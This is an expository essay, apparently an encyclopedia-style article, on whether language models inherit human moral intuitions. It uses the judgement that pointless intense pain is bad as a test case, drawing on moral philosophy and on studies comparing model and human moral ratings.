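# Whether AI trained on human data inherits human moral intuitions

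## What it would mean for an AI to inherit a moral intuition

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from large collections of writing, most of it by people. That writing is full of moral judgements, in novels, court rulings, advice columns and arguments on internet forums, and a program that learns from it might take over some of those judgements along with the grammar. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether this happens, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. *Language Model Moral Competence*, the MINT Lab's overview of the research, observes that tests of moral competence have multiplied over the past three years, and that they reach different conclusions about what models can do because each defines moral competence in its own way.

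Suppose a fox steps into a forgotten trap and spends an hour in agony, and nobody gains anything from it. A person asked whether that hour was bad will say yes, probably at once. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will very likely say yes too, perhaps in the same words. But the person may also wince, and she may go looking for other traps. What do she and the chatbot have in common beyond the words?

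### Moral intuitions in people

A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad that a person finds convincing without inferring it from an argument. Someone who hears about a fox in pain, for example, may find it bad without reasoning from premises about pain and mammals. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state this is. Matt Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an influential view on which an intuition is a "seeming", in which a claim appears true to someone, much as a straight stick half under water appears bent. A seeming differs from a belief, since the stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. It also differs from a hunch or a blind impulse. On this view, a seeming gives a person some justification for believing the claim, though further thought can defeat that justification.

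Psychologists have put more weight on speed and feeling. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of the steps that led to it. Haidt argues that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify the judgement to others. He describes people who heard about a brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most immediately said it was wrong, and still thought so after giving up each of their reasons. Bedke reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene used brain scans to argue that judgements about duties and prohibitions come largely from fast, automatic processing, while judgements that weigh consequences come largely from slow deliberation.

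These accounts matter because nobody has settled whether a language model feels anything. The *Scientific American* article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* takes the common view that such models lack emotion. If that is right and a moral intuition is partly a feeling, then a model cannot have one, even if it gives all the same verdicts that the feeling leads people to give. The missing feeling might also have practical effects. Haidt recalls David Hume's argument that a person who could reason fully but had no moral sentiment would struggle to choose any goals at all. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whose work Bedke discusses, similarly argues that emotion explains why moral intuitions move people to act. But a model might acquire tendencies to act from its training without any feeling, so Hume's point about people does not necessarily apply to models.

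Other philosophers give feeling a smaller part. Robert Audi holds that someone who properly grasps the concepts involved, and reflects a little, can see that the pain of a red-hot poker is a moral reason not to burn a person with it. That account doesn't obviously require the thinker to feel anything, so a machine that had the concepts might be capable of moral intuition. Bedke objects that tying intuition so closely to concepts treats too many disagreements as failures of understanding, since a person can reject someone else's well-considered intuition without misusing any words. Whether a model could have a moral intuition in the full sense therefore depends partly on an unresolved dispute about human intuition. Researchers can more easily investigate a model's predictions, answers and actions in the fox case.

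### How learning to predict text can teach moral judgements

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise the probability of the piece that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that piece, regardless of whether the text is ethical. The error is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 3 when *p* is 0.05.

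The next word in this passage is likely to be "cruel" or something close to it: "Tom held the screaming cat down for an hour because it amused him. His sister said that this was". If Tom instead holds the screaming cat down for a minute while a vet pulls a fish hook out of its paw, "necessary" is a better guess than "cruel". The man, the cat and the screaming are the same in both versions, so a program that only counted which words tend to follow "screaming" would do badly on one of them. To keep its prediction error small on both, a model has to respond to whether the pain did the cat any good, because Tom's sister would respond to that.

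Some research on the internal workings of models fits this picture. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used a simple linear formula to identify moral categories, such as harm or fairness, from a model's internal activity. The paper concludes that large-scale statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit teaching. However, finding a category inside a model does not by itself prove that the model uses it to reach its answers.

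A base model has been through pre-training but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. It continues whatever text it gets. It tends to continue a fur trapper's memoir in the trapper's voice, including any indifference to foxes he has shown, and a letter from an animal charity in the charity's voice. It may respond to a direct question with five more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. It makes little sense to ask what such a model "thinks" about trapping, at least without saying whose words it is continuing.

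Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers, using examples, ratings, written principles or rewards. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The familiar chatbots have been through both stages. So when a chatbot calls the fox's suffering bad, that judgement may come mostly from the many writers who have condemned suffering, from the preferences of a company's raters, or from both. It is also unclear what the training changes inside the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which examines the internal workings of one small model, mentions several possibilities: training might create a special pathway for moral judgement, affect only the surface form of moral text, or spread moral judgement across internal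 states that carry no ethical vocabulary.

Human feelings could leave traces in a model's moral judgements even if the model has no feelings. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, point out that the people who wrote the training text were making the fast, emotional judgements that Haidt and Greene describe. A model could therefore learn the link between emotional words and moral verdicts simply as a pattern in text. To test this, they took contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, and wrote versions in which the narrator mentions a feeling. For example, a narrator who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter feels joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

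Qwen-3-8B, a small model, reacted most. Positive emotions raised its ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Four people who rated 100 of the situations gave slightly higher scores on average with either kind of emotion, and only one of them gave higher scores with positive emotions and lower scores with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' systematic shifts. Four raters are too few to establish that, and each of them rated all three versions of every situation, which may have encouraged them to keep their scores steady. Still, the result raises the possibility that a model can learn the association between feeling and verdict too crudely, and give emotional words more weight than people do.

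### Four senses of inheriting

The claim that a model has inherited a moral judgement is partly about where the judgement came from. A machine that reached the same judgement as people without any human text or human training would agree with them but would have inherited nothing. The claim is also about what the model has ended up with, and "inherited" can mean four different things in that sense.

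In the weakest sense, a model inherits a moral intuition if it can predict people's judgments. It can estimate how many people would call the fox's hour bad, or continue a story in which someone finds the trap. Predicting a judgment doesn't require agreeing with it. An anthropologist who has lived in a village for years can predict which foods the villagers will call unclean without finding them unclean herself. Similarly, a developer could probably post-train a model to answer that animal pain has no moral importance, and that model might still correctly predict that most people would call the fox's hour bad.

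A model inherits more if its own answer matches the verdict people give. A verdict is the final judgement on a case, such as "wrong" or a score from 1 to 7, without the reasons for it. The model's "own answer" is what it replies in its ordinary role as an assistant, when nobody has asked it to play a character or report a survey. The phrase need not imply that the model has a self or an opinion. Researchers have mostly measured these verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked the models to justify their answers.

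Justifications matter because the same verdict can rest on different grounds. The person thinks the hour was bad because of what the fox experienced. A model might call it bad because the trapper broke a rule about inspecting traps, or because the noise would upset people walking past. We can test for this difference by changing the story so that the law permits the trap and nobody is within earshot. The person's verdict will not change, but a verdict that depended on the law or the walkers should disappear.

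Asking for reasons is a weaker test, because the reasons a person or model gives for a verdict need not be what produced it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, call one version of this difficulty the facsimile problem: a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. People do something similar. Those who condemned the brother and sister brought up inbreeding, remembered the contraception, and condemned them anyway. If Haidt is right about how common this is, a model that reaches its verdict in one way and explains it in another resembles a person in that respect. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a model gives the reasons that people give and whether its verdicts respond to the same features of a case as theirs do.

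The answer affects how far anyone should trust a model in untested cases. A University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) article quotes the *Nature* paper's argument that proof of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A model that condemns the trap because traps are often illegal will misjudge a legal one.

In the most demanding sense, a model inherits a moral intuition only if the verdict guides its choices. Suppose a pest-control company uses a model to schedule trap checks, with instructions to keep labour costs down. The model schedules one visit a day, although an inexpensive sensor could report each catch within minutes. When asked about the fox, the same model responds that the hour was bad because the animal suffered for nothing. Its verdict and reasons match the person's, but neither affected the timetable.

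Snoswell and colleagues make the same division when they distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to act on that understanding. They think current models are far better at the first than the second. The survey also suggests why ordinary tests could miss the problem. Almost all of the papers gave the models cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts, and by the survey's count only one made a model find them in a raw stream of information. The instructions for the timetable do not mention pain, so the model may have failed to notice that the question came up. That is a different fault from noticing the pain and giving it no weight, and would presumably need a different remedy.

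A model can also make good choices without being able to give good reasons for them. A company could train its model never to approve a plan that leaves an animal in a trap for more than ten minutes. That rule would spare the fox, but the model might be unable to justify it. So success in one of the four senses does not guarantee success in another.

### Present judgements and reflective ones

The human side of the comparison is also ambiguous. A model might match the judgements people hold now or their reflective judgements, which are the ones they would hold after gaining relevant information, considering objections and removing inconsistencies. Bedke describes a person who starts from what seems true in many cases, looks for the theory that best explains the pattern, and may end by rejecting some of her original intuitions, as she rejects the appearance that a stick in water is bent. He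 also cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who suggests that culture, evolutionary pressures and self-interest influence some ethical intuitions.

Many people will be more upset to see a dog caught in a trap than a rat. Someone who learned that the two animals suffered equally might decide that her reaction to the rat had been a mistake, or she might find a reason to keep the difference. If she changed her mind, she would now consider a model that had copied her first reaction wrong. But if the model had given her later judgement from the start, it would have looked wrong when compared with any survey of what people currently think.

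People's present judgements and their reflective ones probably agree about the fox's hour of agony, so it is a good case to start from. The two can differ in other cases, so we need to examine both how well models match present judgements and whether future models could match reflective ones. A good score on matching present judgements is only weak evidence about matching reflective ones.

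## The judgement that pointless intense pain is bad

Most people would agree that the fox's hour in the trap was bad, but they could mean different things. One person might mean that the hour was bad for the fox, another that it made the world worse, and another that somebody ought to have checked the trap. Comparing people with language models requires a more exact claim. The one used here is that intense pain is bad in itself if it brings no benefit and prevents nothing worse, and if the sufferer neither chose nor deserved it.

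### The words of the judgement

"Pain" here means a sensation that feels awful to the creature that has it. Philosophers disagree about why that is bad. *Pain's Evils* describes two traditional answers: on the dislike theory, a painful sensation is bad because we dislike it, and on the mental state theory, it is bad because it is unpleasant. The fox's pain was bad on either theory. People also differ in what they find awful. Many cannot bear the squeak of chalk but do not mind very similar squeaks. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this odd but not irrational. So if one patient screams at something another hardly notices, that is no objection to the judgement that pointless intense pain is bad.

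"Intense" restricts the judgement to clear cases. A stubbed toe may be bad in itself too, but some people would think it too minor to matter. It is a separate question how many stubbed toes would be as bad as one crushed leg. The judgement doesn't need an exact threshold as long as the examples are well above any plausible one.

Much more depends on the word "pointless". When a vet pulls a fish hook out of a cat's paw, the pain has a point because the cat keeps its paw. The pain of touching a hot stove has a point if it makes a cook snatch her hand away. The pain of an incurable cancer may have no point, because it may not warn of anything the patient or her doctors can do something about. A benefit to somebody other than the sufferer also counts as a point, so the judgement covers fewer cases than it first appears to.

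Calling pain "bad" can mean that it has bad effects, such as lost sleep, a short temper or a limp, or that it is intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself, apart from any effects. Suppose the fox dies at the end of the hour and its pain has no effects. Anyone who still thinks the hour was bad takes the pain to be intrinsically bad. Useful pain can also be intrinsically bad and still be worth having. Pointless pain has no benefit to weigh against its badness, so we can call the whole episode bad.

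The other ambiguity is whether "bad" means bad for someone or simply bad. Losing a chess final is bad for the loser, but a stranger who reads the result has no reason to wish it had gone the other way. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed whether pain is like this in his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*. He calls a value agent-relative if it gives reasons only to the person it belongs to, and agent-neutral if it gives reasons to anyone. If pain has only agent-relative disvalue, each of us has a reason to avoid our own pain but, other things aside, no reason to care about anyone else's. If its disvalue is agent-neutral, anyone has a reason to want any pain to stop. The judgement about pointless pain is the agent-neutral one, so someone who grants only that the hour was bad for the fox has accepted just part of it.

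Something can also be bad without anyone having done wrong. If a falling branch rather than a trap had pinned the fox, its pain would have been just as bad, although nobody would have caused it.

### Stronger claims that do not follow

A person can accept all this and still think that some pain is not bad. A climber might look back on the ache in her arms as part of what made the day good, and she can judge pointless intense pain to be bad without having to regret that ache.

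She also doesn't have to think that pain is the only bad thing. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and Nagel says he is not a hedonist even though he finds the badness of pain self-evident. He could consistently believe that a painless death, or a betrayal the victim never discovers, is bad too.

Accepting the judgement also does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Utilitarianism adds the claim that only total well-being determines what we should do, which Nagel rejects. He describes two other kinds of reason that may limit what we do about pain. Reasons of autonomy come from a person's own projects and attachments, and would allow her to spend an evening practising the cello when she could have spent it raising money for a burns unit. Deontological reasons come from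 other people's claims against mistreatment, and would forbid her to torture one man even to spare five others the same torture. Nagel is not certain that all these reasons exist, and he admits that the badness of pain requires a lot of us when no other reasons apply, as when two injured strangers have one dose of painkiller between them. But a person can consistently believe that pain is bad for everyone and that some ways of reducing it are forbidden.

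### Hard cases

People with pain asymbolia, a condition usually caused by brain damage, can recognise a pinprick as pain without minding it. The judgement that pointless intense pain is bad holds despite this apparent counterexample, because the sensation does not feel awful to them and so is not pain in the relevant sense. This is true whichever theory of pain's badness is right. In *The Badness of Pain* (2020), Gwen Bradford treats asymbolia as a puzzle for dolorism, the theory that pain is bad because of the felt quality of displeasure. Conditionalism, the theory that displeasure is bad only given the person's attitude to it, explains asymbolia more easily, but Bradford thinks it is worse at explaining why ordinary pain is bad. People with asymbolia also risk injury, for example by leaving a hand on a hot stove, but that is a bad effect of the condition and does not show that the sensation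 itself is bad.

The judgement that pointless intense pain is bad does not apply when the sufferer chose the pain or got something out of it. Parfit says someone might prefer the worse of two pains as penance, to toughen herself against later pains, to strengthen her will, or because she thinks that suffering brings wisdom. Other people enjoy some pains. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, argues that unpleasant sensations are bad for a person in the absence of contrary attitudes, but good for her when she likes or values them.

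The exclusion of chosen pain is probably too broad. Parfit also imagines a man who wants to be in great pain in the future, and who knows that he will not enjoy it, feel less guilty or gain in any other way. When the time comes, he will hate the sensations and want them to stop. Most of us would think that this pain was bad and the desire for it irrational. The judgement as stated does not cover him, because he chose the pain, but that is no evidence against the judgement. Leaving this gap lets people agree about the fox without first deciding which choices are good enough.

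The definition excludes deserved pain for a similar reason. Some people believe that a murderer's suffering is fitting, or even good, when it is punishment for his crime. Others believe that nobody deserves intense pain, whatever they have done. Both groups can accept the judgement that pointless intense pain is bad, even if they disagree about whether the pain of a flogging is deserved. Without this exclusion, the first group would have to reject the judgement.

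No such exclusion applies to animals. If the fox feels pain that is awful to it, the judgement covers the fox. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel argues that a person can generalise from the obvious badness of his own suffering to that of other creatures, so the fact that an act will make one of them suffer counts against doing it. Somebody who cares nothing about the fox must therefore deny either that it suffers or that the judgement is true. A person can accept the judgement in full and still doubt whether shrimps or insects feel anything, because that is a question of fact. But people cause most animal pain for the sake of something, such as meat, fur or a medical test. A benefit to people is enough to give the pain a point, so the judgement alone settles very little about farming or animal experiments.

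The judgement applies at any distance, so an earthquake victim's pain on another continent is as bad as a neighbour's. Parfit describes a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but cares little about those a quarter of a mile further off. Parfit calls this irrational, because being just over a mile away is no reason for anyone's suffering to matter less. He does not call it irrational to care more about one's own community. A mother who pays for her son's dentist before she gives to an earthquake appeal may simply think she owes him more, without believing that his toothache is worse than a crushed leg.

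### Nagel's argument that anyone's pain matters to everyone

The agent-neutral part of the judgement is the hardest to defend. Nagel begins with the claim, which almost nobody denies, that a person has a reason not to put his hand on a hot stove. He then considers this claim from an outside view, which sets aside which person in the world one is. From that view, pain could be not bad at all, bad only for the person who has it, or simply bad.

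Nagel finds the middle answer peculiar. It implies that a man with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin, but that there is no reason for him to have the aspirin. Each person would have reason to pursue a result that was worthless from every point of view except their own.

Some values may be like that. Nagel has no wish to run a marathon, and he thinks an outsider need not endorse the value that runners see in it. But he argues that pain is different, because wanting it to stop is not a personal project. Someone with a burn does not decide to want relief or have to be taught to want it. He wants the pain to stop because it is bad. *The View from Nowhere* (Nagel, 1986) adds that the sufferer's perception of his pain as bad, at its most basic, does not include the thought that the pain is his. He feels that the experience "ought not to go on, whoever is having it", and an onlooker can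 rightly adopt that attitude.

The lectures illustrate the point with a man in hospital with burns after a fire. He understands why he and his groaning neighbour each have a reason to want a painkiller for their own pain, but he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to get one. Nagel calls the question crazy. The man has a reason to want his neighbour's pain relieved because it is just as awful as his own.

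In *Pain and the Quantum Leap to Agent-Neutral Value*, George Carlson (1990) replies that this does not follow. Two pains can be equally awful even if each gives a reason only to the person who has it. Similarly, two finalists may want equally badly to win without either having a reason to want the other to win. Nagel would answer that pain, unlike winning, is not a project. But Carlson argues that Nagel needs to show that the awfulness itself is agent-neutral, and that the example of the man in the burns unit only makes it feel that way.

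Nagel concedes part of this in advance. He says that because he finds the badness of pain self-evident, he can hardly find anything more certain to support it with, and that denying it would be unreasonable but not inconsistent. His main claim is that the doubter has to give the argument, because once we consider the possibility that burn pains are simply bad, it is the natural thing to believe. Readers who share the intuition will probably accept this, but others will think he has assumed what he had to prove.

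Other philosophers reach similar practical conclusions by different routes. In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels (1998) argues that a person in severe pain has evidence that the pain is bad in some way. He then extends the argument to conclude that this person has as much basic reason to promote another person's pleasure and freedom from pain as his own. Christine Korsgaard thinks values are best understood as intersubjective, dependent on relations between persons, rather than as belonging to either of Nagel's two categories. On her view, the man in hospital can have a reason to care about his neighbour even if pain is not bad from an impersonal point of view. It is less obvious what this view implies about a fox that nobody ever finds.

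Nagel also defends the more ambitious thesis that claims about reasons can be true whatever anyone believes or wants. The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that objective values would be very strange entities, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replies that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not an extra entity or property. This dispute matters for arguments that we would believe pain was bad whether or not it was, but people judge pointless intense pain to be bad without settling it.

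### The man who does not mind agony on Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example concerns a person's own pain. David Hume argued that a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. To test this, Parfit describes a man who cares about his future as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he will care about the pain as much as anybody would.

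Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, although the man has made no mistake about the facts, because the agony falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. The man chose the operation, so the judgement about pointless pain does not strictly cover his case, but the example tests an assumption behind that judgement. If agony gives a person a reason to avoid it even when he knows everything relevant and does not care, then his present wish to avoid it cannot be what makes it bad.

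Parfit compares this with the much more common habit of caring less about pain the further off it is. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he points out that postponing an ordeal won't make it less painful when it comes, and that we will still be the ones who suffer it. The man is closer to ordinary life than he seems, since real people put off going to the dentist and end up with something worse.

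Sharon Street replied with *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Richard Chappell summarizes and answers her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). By his account, Street thinks the man seems irrational partly because Parfit has told us so little about him, and she offers two ways to fill in the story.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plans the operation, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to get out of it. Street observes that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new person took over the body every Tuesday, which complicates the case because the Monday man may be wronging someone else.

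In the other, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on every day of the week, including Tuesday. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him detached from his pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. His preference looks far less mad once we know this. He seems to be a coherent agent with unusual attitudes, and Street defends him as one.

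Chappell objects that a change in Indy's experience explains his preference, so he is not really a case of indifference to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He resembles a patient who has asymbolia once a week. Parfit later held that a sensation counts as agony only if the person dislikes it, which implies that Indy is not in agony on Tuesdays.

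Chappell separates the day from the experience by giving Indy a choice. A machine could make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he wouldn't feel detached. Or it could make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he is choosing the worse suffering because of its date, and Chappell thinks he then looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

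Chappell's reply succeeds against the version of Indy who only seemed reasonable because he wasn't suffering. It is weaker against a defender of Street who accepts the second choice and says that Indy is strange but not mistaken. Indy has not contradicted himself, and he has no false beliefs when he chooses. To call him irrational, we have to rely on the intuition that agony matters whatever day it comes on, which is very close to what the example was meant to support. The exchange therefore gives us little reason to expect every coherent thinker to judge that pointless intense pain is bad. People may share this judgement because they can all recognise a reason, or because they all care about similar things.

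### Two buttons

A thought experiment from discussions of machine ethics tries to show that reasoning, without sympathy, can lead someone from judging his own pain bad to judging a stranger's pain bad. In it, you will soon suffer a great deal unless you press a button. You feel no fear, can think for as long as you like, and know that you would not look back on the suffering as worthwhile. Nearly everyone would press the button.

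Now the suffering will happen to a stranger, who would not think it worthwhile either. If you don't press the button, you will feel no guilt or empathy, nobody will punish you in this life or another, and you will take no pleasure in the stranger's pain. Would you press this one?

Most readers will presumably say yes again. No one has been hurt yet in either case, so pressing is not a reflex. You know from experience what suffering is like, you know that other people can feel it, and you judge that it would be better if it did not happen. Defenders of the example conclude that people use the same kind of reasoning both times, and that it does not depend on a peculiarly human emotion. If so, a rational machine might be able to follow it.

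The example makes one selfish explanation less plausible. If you would press the second button even though you would feel nothing either way, you cannot be doing it to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. The example is much less successful at ruling out empathy. In the story you will not feel bad later, but you are imagining the stranger's suffering now, with your normal sympathy, and that sympathy may be why pressing seems obviously better. It would be better to ask people who feel unusually little empathy, though even they would have learned from others what they are supposed to say.

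The second button is also free. You would press it even if you only slightly preferred that the stranger not suffer, so pressing it doesn't show how much weight you give to his pain. If pressing cost a month's wages, many people would still press the first button and fewer would press the second. A person who presses only the first may not be making any mistake in reasoning. Parfit thinks the Tuesday man is irrational, but he says that having no concern for others is deplorable and may not be irrational. To show that such a person is mistaken, we would need something like Nagel's argument, and Carlson found a gap in that argument. It is a further question whether someone who did see that the stranger's pain was bad would have to care enough to press.

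### How widely people share the judgement

The claim that pain is bad for the person who has it has about as much support as any claim about human values. Nagel notes that people who avoid pain rarely give a further reason for doing so, whereas those who seek it usually have one, such as guilt or sexual masochism. Religious teaching also supports the claim. Preachers in several traditions have threatened sinners with torment after death, and the threat would make no sense to an audience that saw nothing bad in torment. But this is evidence only for the agent-relative part of the judgement, because a believer who fears Hell for himself may be quite content for other people to go there.

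The historical record is more mixed for the agent-neutral part. From the Middle Ages until the eighteenth century, courts in much of Europe tortured suspects to make them confess. Among the Sateré-Mawé of the Brazilian Amazon, boys become men by wearing gloves full of stinging bullet ants. Crowds in early modern Paris burned cats on midsummer bonfires, and the English baited bears with dogs until Parliament banned it in 1835. All these people knew they were causing intense pain, which raises the question of whether they rejected the judgement.

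Most of these people could have accepted that pointless intense pain is bad. The judges wanted the truth about a crime, and the boys are proving their courage to people whose respect they want. Even the crowd at the bonfire could have said that burning the cats brought luck or entertainment. So people can easily agree that pointless pain is bad, yet they may disagree completely about which pain is pointless. The cats are the hardest example to explain this way, because it is difficult to believe that the crowd gave their agony any weight. Some of the onlookers probably thought that a cat's pain was bad only for the cat.

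Practices like these are indirect evidence, because a custom shows what a society allowed, and some people who watched a cat burn may have been horrified and kept quiet. A more direct test would be to describe the fox to people in many societies and vary one thing at a time: whether the animal is a fox or a child, whether anyone gains from the pain, whether the victim is a thief or a member of another tribe. If nearly everyone condemned the pain when there was no excuse for it, and disagreed only about which excuses were good, that would be strong evidence that the judgement is common to human beings. If some people saw nothing bad in pain they called useless, that would be evidence against it.

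Variation between cultures does not by itself show that there is no right answer. Nagel argues that people disagree most where they have something to gain from the answer, and that ethics is full of such cases. He compares moral disagreement with the disputes over whether the earth moves round the sun and whether Captain Dreyfus was a spy. Both questions had true answers that powerful people did not want to hear. A trapper has a motive for thinking that an hour in a trap does a fox no great harm, so his memoirs may be a poor guide to what he would have thought if he had made his living another way.

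## How closely the verdicts and reasons of models match those of people

Most people and most chatbots would say it is bad for a fox to spend an hour in a trap, but that is one easy case. To find out how far the agreement extends, researchers give people and models the same cases and compare their answers. Their conclusions depend partly on how they measure agreement, because the same answers can show almost perfect agreement on one measure and poor agreement on another.

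### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If people and a model each label 100 acts as wrong or not wrong, and their labels match on 88 of them, agreement is 88%. Much of that agreement may be due to chance. If people and the model each called 90 of the acts wrong, the model could have assigned its labels at random and still matched people on about 82 acts, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

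Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If people and the model had each called half of the acts wrong, chance agreement would be only 0.5, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

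Labels don't show how wrong an act is, so a murder and a small lie may both count as "wrong". Many researchers therefore ask for ratings and calculate the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. They can also calculate the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the model's rating and the human one, regardless of which is higher.

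Suppose people rate four acts 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very good), and a model rates them 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each model rating is 3 less than twice the human rating, so the correlation is 1. But the ratings differ by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, or one point on average. The model ranks the acts in the same order as people but exaggerates the differences between them. This doesn't matter if we only want a ranking, but it would if the acts were posts and a moderator deleted every post rated below 2. She would delete one post using the model's ratings and none using people's.

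### Near-perfect correlations

The best-known figure in this field is a correlation of 0.95 between people's average ratings of 464 short scenarios and those of GPT-3.5. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, using the version of the model called text-davinci-003. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a waiter to saving somebody from an oncoming car. For one of the five sets, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group of raters.

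Dillion and colleagues called this result an anecdote and suggested that moral scenarios may be easy for a model because so much depends on a few obvious features: someone who acts deliberately, some damage, and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 matched people less well where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology cannot do without human subjects. The test gave GPT-3.5 16 example scenarios before it rated the rest, so it may have measured how well the model could continue a human pattern more than how it would answer without examples.

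A correlation near 1 is weaker evidence of agreement when the acts are a mixture of good and bad. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, gave 30 of the same scenarios to American participants and four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model with extra training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. But on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 for the 16 good acts and from −3.5 to −1.9 for the 14 bad ones. A program that gave every good act one fixed score and every bad act a lower one would have a correlation of about 0.99 with those averages. The results therefore show that the models could distinguish good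 acts from bad ones, but show very little about whether they could judge which bad acts were worse.

Despite the correlation, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed from people's by about 0.9 points on average, and they were more extreme on 29 of the 30 acts. The two widest gaps both involved pain. People rated breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information at −2.30, while the model rated it at −3.94. People rated a man whipping his pony for breaking out of its pen at −1.96, while the model rated it at −3.58. In both scenarios the pain was inflicted for a purpose, and participants disagreed widely about the act, perhaps because some of them thought the purpose made it less wrong. Two scenarios and one small model cannot establish much, but the pattern is consistent with people agreeing about pointless pain while disagreeing about which pain is pointless.

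In a preregistered study, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the average ratings that 940 people gave 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the ratings of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were almost perfect, but according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models gave the same score to many situations that people rated differently.

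Averaging may explain part of this. If nine people rate a theft −4 and a tenth rates it 0, their average is −3.6, and a model that gives the most common answer, −4, will look too harsh. An average of hundreds of ratings can also fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single answer is usually a round number. So GPT-4o might resemble an ordinary person more closely than it resembles the average of 940 people. Dillion and colleagues similarly warned that any one model can stand in for only a single participant.

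Models agreed with people much less on harder cases. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues), published in the same year as the 0.95 correlation, used 62 moral dilemmas that psychologists had designed to pull people in different directions. In one, an explosives expert can save a crowd only by dropping a concrete block on a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident, and 72% of the people asked said this was permissible. The researchers counted a dilemma as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of the 25 people who answered it said the action was permissible, and 29 of the 62 were ambiguous.

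GPT-4 gave the human answer (yes, no or ambiguous) to 41.9% of the dilemmas, the highest figure for any model but below the 47% that a program would have scored by always answering "ambiguous". GPT-4 had still learned something about the clear cases. Given one dilemma in which most people permitted the act and another in which most forbade it, GPT-4 was more favourable to the permitted act about 74% of the time. The results of the two 2023 studies are compatible, since one asked mostly about acts that nearly everyone can judge easily and the other looked for acts that people find hard to judge.

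### The same verdict for different reasons

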